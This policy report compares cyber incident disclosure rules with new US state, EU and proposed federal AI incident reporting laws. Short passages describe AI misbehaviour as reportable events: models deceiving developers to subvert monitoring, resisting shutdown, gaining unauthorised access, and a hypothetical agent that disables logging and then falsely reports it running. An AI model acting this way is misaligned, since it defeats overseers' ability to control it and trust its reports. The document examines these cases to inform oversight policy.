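# What the first years of mandatory cyber incident disclosure reveal about reporting AI incidents

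## Why governments require cyber incident reports, and the rules in force

A cyber incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data, such as a theft of customer records or a ransomware attack that locks a hospital out of its files. Firms once had wide freedom to decide whom to tell about an incident. American states began to narrow that freedom in the early 2000s with breach notification laws, and the EU followed in May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required listed companies to disclose serious incidents to investors within days. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more than a set amount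 of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for "serious incidents". Regulators and firms have years of experience with the cyber rules but very little with the AI laws.

### Why a breached firm stays silent

Firms have a reason to keep breaches quiet, because disclosure can hurt them and mostly benefits other people. In the release that adopted its disclosure rule, the SEC (2023) listed the possible costs of an incident: interrupted business, lost revenue, ransom, repairs, liability to the people affected, litigation and damage to reputation. The firm bears costs such as ransom and repairs whether or not anyone hears of the attack. Lawsuits and reputational damage mostly follow once outsiders find out, so a firm can hope to avoid them by keeping quiet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026)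 quotes Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on how disclosure helps others: "one organization's detection is another's protection". Another company running the same software could patch it, a customer could freeze a credit file, and an investor could avoid overpaying for the shares, but none of them pays the firm for the warning.

Plane crashes are visible to everyone, and pilots comply with reporting rules partly because the authorities can revoke their certificates. In cybersecurity, by contrast, fear of liability has produced a culture of secrecy, and any investigating board would first have to find out that an incident had happened, according to *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a study of how aviation's safety methods might apply to cybersecurity. Federal prosecutors charged Uber's former chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, over his failure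 to report a 2016 data breach to federal investigators. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited that case in *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* and blamed underreporting on the combination of companies' reluctance to share bad news and vague, overlapping legal duties. Underreporting is hard to measure because successfully hidden incidents can't be counted, and the SEC wrote only that companies "may be" underreporting.

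The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, argued in *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* that forcing firms to share threat information with the authorities tends to make them share less, especially where the law gives them little protection from liability. The FBI also worries that firms share too little through its voluntary channels. Brett Leatherman, who heads its cyber division, said in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026) that industry misunderstands what the bureau does with the data it collects during incidents.

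### What a report is for

A duty to report helps only if the report reaches someone who can use it, and the possible users need different things.

Investors need to know how an incident will affect the company, while victims need to know what the thief took and how to protect themselves. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, explained in *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) that American state breach laws inform consumers so that they can guard against identity theft, while most federal rules inform regulators so that they can manage risk. The authorities who respond to an attack need technical traces quickly. On its revised reporting form, as Mascellino described it, CISA asks whether the attacker used malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It uses the answers to connect separate attacks into campaigns and warn the next targets. Learning across an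 industry takes longer and depends on information about root causes and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* found that independent and reliable investigations were rare in cybersecurity, and urged any future board to publish its reports as far as practicable.

The cyber policy scholar Jason Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments have written their reporting rules before settling which decisions and actions the reports should drive. Those uses should be settled first because they determine the deadline and the fields on the form. The American system shows little sign of this planning. By the federal government's own count, which Healey cites, it has 13 separate forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another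 agency's form. State breach notices and foreign rules add further requirements, including India's six-hour reporting deadline.

Healey's argument matters in practice because a report written within a day of discovery can warn other targets but cannot include a root cause that takes weeks to find. Waiting for the root cause would make the report too late to warn anyone. The EU's NIS2 directive, on the security of essential services, deals with this by splitting the report in three. The firm sends an early warning within 24 hours, mainly on whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could cross borders. An initial assessment of severity is due within 72 hours, and a final report with the likely root cause is due a month after that.

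The purpose of a report also affects who may read it. Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a regulator-only report goes in confidence to a public authority. Investors who trade on an open market need public disclosure. Responders can work with confidential reports, which can include technical detail that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. But outsiders cannot compare a confidential report with what they know, or notice that a firm never filed one. Some rules fall between the two. Under US health privacy rules, a company that loses unsecured patient data must write to the patients within 60 days of discovery, telling them what kinds of information the breach exposed and what steps to take. It must also alert prominent media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state.

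### The main rules

The EU rows below describe the legislation as adopted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US | The SEC's public filing system | The company's own decision that an incident is material | Four business days after that decision | Yes |
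| US state breach notification laws | Organisations holding residents' personal data | Affected residents; in many states also the state attorney general | Unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, defined types of personal data | Varies: "without unreasonable delay", or a fixed limit, often 30 to 60 days | Partly: victims receive letters, and some states publish the notices |
| US banking agencies' 36-hour rule (2021) | Banks | Their main federal regulator | An incident that materially disrupts the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred | No |
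| CIRCIA (2022) | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | CISA | A qualifying cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying | No, except in anonymised form |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Organisations that control personal data | National data protection authority; affected people if the risk to them is high | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; affected people "without undue delay" | No, though victims may learn of it |
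| NIS2, Article 23 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport and health | National response team or other competent authority | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Not by default; the authority may inform the public |
| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | National financial supervisor | A major incident in information technology | Four hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; then an intermediate and a final report | No, though clients must hear if it affects their financial interests |
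| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report | No, though the manufacturer must inform users |

NIS2 is a directive, so its duties bind firms through national laws, which member states had to adopt by October 2024. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, well before most of its other requirements. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, covers companies in 16 sectors from dams to financial services, but as of November 2026 its deadlines did not yet bind them because the final rule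 was still under review at the White House. Its design is close to what industry asked for. In testimony to a House committee, Miller (2021) recommended a deadline of no less than 72 hours, guaranteed confidentiality and protection from liability.

One attack can trigger several reporting deadlines. Suppose intruders steal customer records from a listed American bank with clients in France and disrupt its payments. The bank must tell its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that the disruption qualifies as reportable, and the French data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the theft. It must write to American customers on timetables that differ by state. It must also inform investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which may be before or after it notifies customers.

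### Item 1.05, step by step

Companies listed in the US file a short report called Form 8-K when a significant event occurs. Each type of event has a numbered item, and Item 1.05 covers material cyber incidents. Item 8.01, headed "Other Events", is voluntary and has no deadline, so a company can use it for an incident it has not judged material. Item 1.05 became binding on 18 December 2023 for most companies and on 15 June 2024 for smaller ones, and banking trade groups have since campaigned for its repeal. The steps below follow the text the SEC adopted in 2023.

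The sequence starts with discovery, which studies of these filings date to the day a firm says it first learned of the incident. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the company's information systems or the data in them. The definition covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so after a breach at a cloud provider, the provider, its customer, both or neither may have to file. When asked at the SEC's meeting what "related" meant, staff director Erik Gerding suggested repeated attacks by the same culprit or through the same vulnerability, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo.

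The four-day clock starts when a company determines that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay", but Gerding confirmed at the meeting that there is no fixed limit in days. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" and softened the phrase after companies objected that it would push them into conclusions before they had the facts. The SEC considers a delay unreasonable if, for example, a board committee postpones its meeting on the question beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or a company rewrites its incident procedures to give itself longer to assess severity. A company also may not wait for complete information. If intruders have taken large quantities of especially important data, it may know enough to decide while the investigation continues.

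The test of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders must learn before a vote. A fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider ..." or, put another way, if it would have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of information available. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition to buying and selling shares. For uncertain events, the Court in that case weighed the probability of the event against its size, so a one-in-ten chance of losing half a company's customers could be material even though the certain loss of a few laptops is not. The SEC declined to set a threshold in dollars. Harm to reputation, customer relations or competitiveness can make an incident material, as can the prospect of lawsuits or regulatory action, and a company in doubt should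 side with investors.

A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely impact, including on finances. The SEC dropped a proposal to require companies to state whether the incident was continuing, whether data were compromised and how far repairs had progressed. Companies may leave out technical detail that would hinder their response. If some of the required information is not yet available, the company must say so in the filing and amend it within four business days of obtaining the information.

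A company that misses the deadline faces limited penalties. It keeps its right to use a simplified form for selling new securities, and a narrow safe harbour (a rule that shields a firm from some liability) prevents the failure to file from counting by itself as securities fraud. The SEC refused a broader safe harbour for deciding whether an incident is material, reasoning that a company that follows its normal procedures can already show good faith.

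A company can delay disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety only if the US Attorney General notifies the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond 120 days requires an SEC order. The FBI and the Justice Department issued instructions on how to apply, which a law firm summarised in *Cyber Incident Reporting Guidance*. Telecommunications companies can separately delay disclosure by up to seven business days, because another federal rule required them to notify the Secret Service and the FBI before telling the public.

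A company that discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March 2026 and judges it material on Thursday 19 March must file by Wednesday 25 March, 23 days after discovery. If the Attorney General granted every delay available, the deadline would move to 23 July. If the company had instead judged the intrusion material on 19 May, it could have filed on 26 May and still met the four-business-day limit (25 May was a public holiday). The only possible complaint would then be that the company took unreasonably long to decide.

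### The SEC's reasons and Peirce's dissent

The SEC issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and 2018 but concluded that the guidance had not worked well enough. Companies disclosed incidents in annual reports, in press releases or on their websites, in varying detail, and some never addressed whether the incident was material. The SEC cited figures from the research firm Audit Analytics showing that public companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011 and 188 in 2021. In 2021, they took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days (median 56) to disclose it. The SEC acknowledged that these figures cannot show how long companies waited to disclose incidents they already knew were material.

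Delayed disclosure matters to investors because shares trade at the wrong price until the breach is public, and anyone who knows of it earlier, including the attacker, can profit. Researchers measure such price effects with an event study, which tracks a share's price around the date of an announcement. The abnormal return is the part of the price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain. In the SEC's view, CIRCIA reports could not keep investors informed because they stay confidential and exist to help the government respond.

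Three of the five commissioners voted for the rule. Hester Peirce voted against it. In her statement, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, she argued that the SEC could already punish companies for hiding material incidents and had not explained why that power was not enough. She also thought the agency had exceeded its authority and dismissed the cost. One commenter had estimated the cost at up to $523 million initially and $308 million a year afterwards. The SEC called that a significant overstatement but acknowledged that it generally could not quantify the costs itself.

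Peirce worried more that filings would help attackers. An intruder could learn from a filing when the company noticed the attack, how much it knows and how much the damage could cost, all of which would help in setting a ransom, and could get updates from each amendment. She also warned that investors might overreact to a vague early notice, and wrote that getting approval for the Attorney General's exception within four days "will be quite a feat". The SEC had partly addressed these concerns by cutting technical detail from the filing. It accepted that disclosure alone could still tip off an attacker, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

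## The laws that require AI developers to report incidents

As the law firm Alston & Bird noted, California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU has applied a similar duty to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. In all four places, developers report in confidence to a public authority, so these laws resemble CIRCIA and NIS2 more than the SEC's Item 1.05.

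### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone without authorisation accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who holds them can run the model.)
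- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material chance that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft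 if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights from its servers unless someone is hurt, although few security failures could be more serious for the developer. Only the deception category covers near misses, in which nobody is harmed, and it is the hardest category to apply because there is no agreed measure of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second category is also unclear, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a disaster above a certain size and does not settle whether a smaller harm of the same type, such as an unsupervised cyberattack costing $100 million, counts as that risk materialising.

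New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories almost word for word, so their laws have the same gaps. New York did this by rewriting its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and its Senate counterpart, and Illinois did it in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states exclude a fall in the value of shares from "property damage", although the SEC wrote its rule to protect investors from that loss.

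### Deadlines, contents and secrecy in the three states

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
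| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Open to public-records requests? | No | No | No |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

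*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also compared the three laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, called them a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

The laws differ most in when the reporting period begins. Suppose a developer learns facts on Monday 1 March 2027 that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred, and confirms the incident on Friday 12 March. Illinois requires the report by 4 March. So does New York on the natural reading of its law, although the text names two starting points without stating that the earlier one governs. In California the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on confirming it, which would give it until 27 March. New York adopted its stricter trigger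 late. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty limited to incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators secured changes to both before she signed the bill in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). When the period begins with the facts a company learns rather than with its own conclusion, the company has less room for the slow deliberation that Item 1.05 permits.

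The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. None of the three laws requires a root cause, a list of those affected or a description of repairs. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report, whereas Item 1.05 and NIS2 both require a follow-up.

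Healey's question about what a report is for also applies to these laws. California's legislature wanted prompt reports for emergency response, to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a longer-term purpose, generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. A date and a short statement could be enough to start an emergency response, though 15 days is a long wait for one, but they would give policymakers little evidence of why a model misbehaved.

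Members of the public may also report incidents. The state agencies must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The largest developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Those summaries could alert an agency to a danger before it leads to an incident.

All the incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. California's legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could do this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. People outside government will have to rely on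 the annual summaries, which contain only anonymised and aggregated information and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the laws, the summaries go to the governor and legislators. Publication is not expressly required, although reports of this kind usually become public.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but only "large" ones, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, face a civil penalty for failing to do so. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

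New York has done the most to set up enforcement. Its AI oversight office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Registered developers will share the cost of running DIGIT.

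The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could use that power to require a follow-up report that identifies the root cause, without new legislation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Regulations could supply that detail, including what counts as a loss of control.

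### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for developers of powerful general-purpose models and another for makers of AI systems for sensitive uses.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15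 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death or serious injury meets the EU threshold, which is far below the American threshold of 50 people.

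The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Type of serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
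| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's second row makes the theft of model weights reportable whether or not it injures anyone, which fills the largest gap in the American definitions. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. NIS2 uses the same staged design for cyber incidents, with less time at each stage. Under the Code, a report covers the chain of events, the harm and the victims, the model's role, the developer's response and a root-cause analysis. It also covers related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The authorities must protect confidential information in the reports, and Article 55 does not provide for an annual public summary.

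Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling some medical devices. Once a provider has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

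This second duty has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, Europe's evidence on AI incident reports will come mainly from the developers of general-purpose models.

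### Bills in Congress

As of December 2026, no federal statute imposes a comparable duty on frontier developers. Two House bills would, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive incident reports. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier draft allowed 15 days for reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

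The bill starts from California's four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. As the LessWrong commentary points out, three of the four categories would then require no harm. Frontier developers of every size would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation. A developer that delayed a report by 30 days could owe $30 million under this bill. Under SB 53, it could owe at most $1 million if California's courts treated the delay as one violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations. Congress would receive an anonymised summary by 1 January 2028 and every year after that.

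The FRONTIER Act's potential effect on the state laws is contentious. The bill grew out of one part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says the bill sets a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Each of the state laws already allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal reporting standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require a copy of every report.

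Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different design in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor. Developers that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report, from the point at which they knew or reasonably believed that something reportable had occurred. The list of reportable events is much longer than California's:

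- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of weights, and attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, nuclear and similar weapons
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security
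- near misses, where a serious risk was reasonably likely and only luck or a third party prevented it, rather than the developer's own safeguards

In exchange, the bill offers a strong safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone proved the case with evidence from independent sources, and officials could still act on the report to avert a danger. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $2 million a day. Congressional leaders would hear of the most urgent reports within 48 hours.

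Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. The evaluators are the most relevant to incident reporting, because they could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to report it.

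### How an AI incident differs from a cyber incident

Some AI incidents are cyber incidents. If an intruder steals model weights from a developer listed in the US, the theft meets the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident, and the developer must file an Item 1.05 report if the theft is material. Experience with cyber disclosure applies directly to such a theft, but less well to harm caused by the developer's own model.

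An AI developer has more to lose from reporting an incident than a breached firm does. The breached firm is usually the victim of a crime, whereas a developer whose model has broken into someone else's system or deceived the developer's own engineers would be reporting a fault in its own product, and could face lawsuits and pressure to withdraw it. Outsiders are also less likely to reveal an incident that the developer hides. Ransomware gangs often name the companies that refuse to pay them, but nobody has that motive when a model evades monitoring on its developer's own servers. AI developers will therefore probably comply less than companies have under the cyber rules. These differences also strengthen the case for a legal duty, since developers would report even less voluntarily. Peirce's main objection to the SEC rule is somewhat weaker for AI incidents because there may be no extortionist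 reading the report, though a detailed account of how a model got past its controls could help people who want to misuse it.

Harm from an AI incident may also fall mostly on outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a developer's coding agent broke into a French retailer's customer records while doing a routine task, the retailer would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The retailer would know less about the incident than the developer, which would hold the logs that could explain why the agent did it. Yet SB 53 would require nothing from the developer unless the agent had also deceived it in a dangerous way or the damage was enormous.

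Rules written for investors do not close that gap. An incident can badly hurt a third party but barely change the developer's finances. Such an incident is not material, so Item 1.05 does not apply. Evidence about share prices is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI incident matters. But breach notification was justified on the grounds that people at risk cannot protect themselves from something they have not heard of, and that argument is stronger for AI incidents whose victims never chose to deal with the developer.

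Developers may also struggle to tell whether anything reportable has happened. Investigators of a suspected break-in can usually establish whether someone entered a system without permission. But suppose an AI agent switches off a logging tool that was slowing its work, then tells the engineers that the tool is still running. The developer has to decide whether the agent used a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring or made an error, and whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, likens the phrase "critical safety incident" to the problem with CIRCIA, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Companies judging materiality can at least draw on court decisions going back to 1976.

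The cyber record is more useful on this point, because companies also decide for themselves whether a cyber incident is material, and they have an interest in the answer. How they used that discretion under Item 1.05 is the best available guide to how AI developers will use it. The uncertainty is also a reason to collect reports of doubtful cases and near misses. Each developer sees only its own, while an agency that saw several companies' borderline cases could work out where the reporting threshold should be. The agency would need a way to sort these reports, and Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to triage incident information.

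Finally, the AI laws cover very few companies. Several thousand companies file with the SEC, enough for researchers to count reports, compare delays and estimate average effects on share prices. Only a small number can afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. Two reports in a year would be too few for statistical analysis, and an anonymised summary of two incidents at well-known companies might either identify them or omit nearly everything of interest. But a small group is much easier to supervise. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, so their officials will know which companies ought to be reporting and could call each one that has not reported any incidents.

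## Which incidents get reported

An AI developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may have decided that none met the reporting threshold. Developers apply that threshold themselves, just as listed companies judge whether their own cyber incidents are material. Three years of SEC filings show how companies use this discretion.

### From mandatory to voluntary filings

Most of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 did not describe a material incident. Of the eleven that had filed by 28 March 2024, nine identified no material impact, according to tracking by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton cited in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024). The clothing company V.F. Corporation filed three days before the rule took effect and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether a cyberattack was likely to materially affect its finances.

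The law firm Perkins Coie described such reports as "abundance of caution" filings. A company that filed early under Item 1.05 would be hard to accuse of missing the deadline. It also avoided conceding that the incident was material by leaving that question open.

On 21 May 2024, the SEC's staff objected to companies using Item 1.05 for incidents that they had judged immaterial or had not yet judged. In a statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024) encouraged them to use a different item, such as Item 8.01. He worried that investors would otherwise confuse minor incidents with material ones, but wrote that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure. The statement had no legal force and did not relax the rule. Companies that file under Item 8.01 before deciding whether an incident is material must still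 decide without unreasonable delay (footnote 4). If they then find it material, they have four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

Companies immediately began to favor Item 8.01 over Item 1.05. According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), 17 companies used Item 1.05 before the statement, and nine used it between the statement and the end of 2024. Six companies used Item 8.01 for a cyber incident in 2024 before the statement, and 28 did so afterwards. Item 1.05's share of the disclosures therefore fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter. Roughly five companies a month disclosed incidents in both periods, which suggests that the statement moved disclosures from one item to the other without reducing their number.

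SEC staff sent 14 comment letters to companies that had filed under Item 1.05 between 24 May and 26 July 2024. One went to AT&T, which had reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records covering nearly all its customers. AT&T had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to have a material impact on its finances, and the staff asked why it had chosen Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impacts to disclose, but the staff disagreed.

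That exchange is hard to reconcile with Gerding's statement, in which he accepts that an incident can be so significant that a company judges it material before determining its impact. In that case the company should file under Item 1.05 and amend the filing later. The theft of records on almost every customer of a national phone company looks like such an incident. A lawyer who read both the statement and the AT&T letters could reasonably have advised the next client to file under Item 8.01.

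### Why the counts differ

Several organisations have counted these filings, and their totals differ. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, found that 41 companies had disclosed new incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Debevoise, another law firm, updated its tracker in May 2026, and the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki summarised the results. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label almost 293,000 Form 8-K filings by the type of event they described, regardless of the item number the company had chosen. The model labelled 309 as cyber incidents.

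| Count | Period | Unit | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | December 2023 to end of 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 (2024 only) |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to 2025 | Companies, ignoring amendments | 15 | 26 |
| ComplianceHub.Wiki, summarising Debevoise | December 2023 to May 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |
| Dolphin and colleagues | January 2022 to June 2026 | Filings | 48 | 261 under all other items, including filings from before the rule |

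Some of the differences arise because sources count different things, such as companies, incidents or filings. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by a vendor of SEC filing data, River Financial Corp filed one Item 1.05 report in June 2026 and amended it three times over the next five weeks, so one incident at one company produced four filings. ComplianceHub.Wiki adds 29 companies to 50 companies and calls the sum "79 total filings", although five companies appear in both groups and any of them may have filed several times.

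Item 8.01 is also harder to count than Item 1.05. Companies use it for everything from clinical trial results to mergers, so a researcher has to search the text for cyber incidents and decide which ones qualify. This may be why Debevoise found 28 voluntary filers in the last seven months of 2024, while Greenberg Traurig found only 26 over a longer period. The two firms' counts agree much more closely for Item 1.05. Debevoise counted six new filers between 28 March and 21 May 2024 and nine more by the end of the year, for a total of 15, the same number Greenberg Traurig found.

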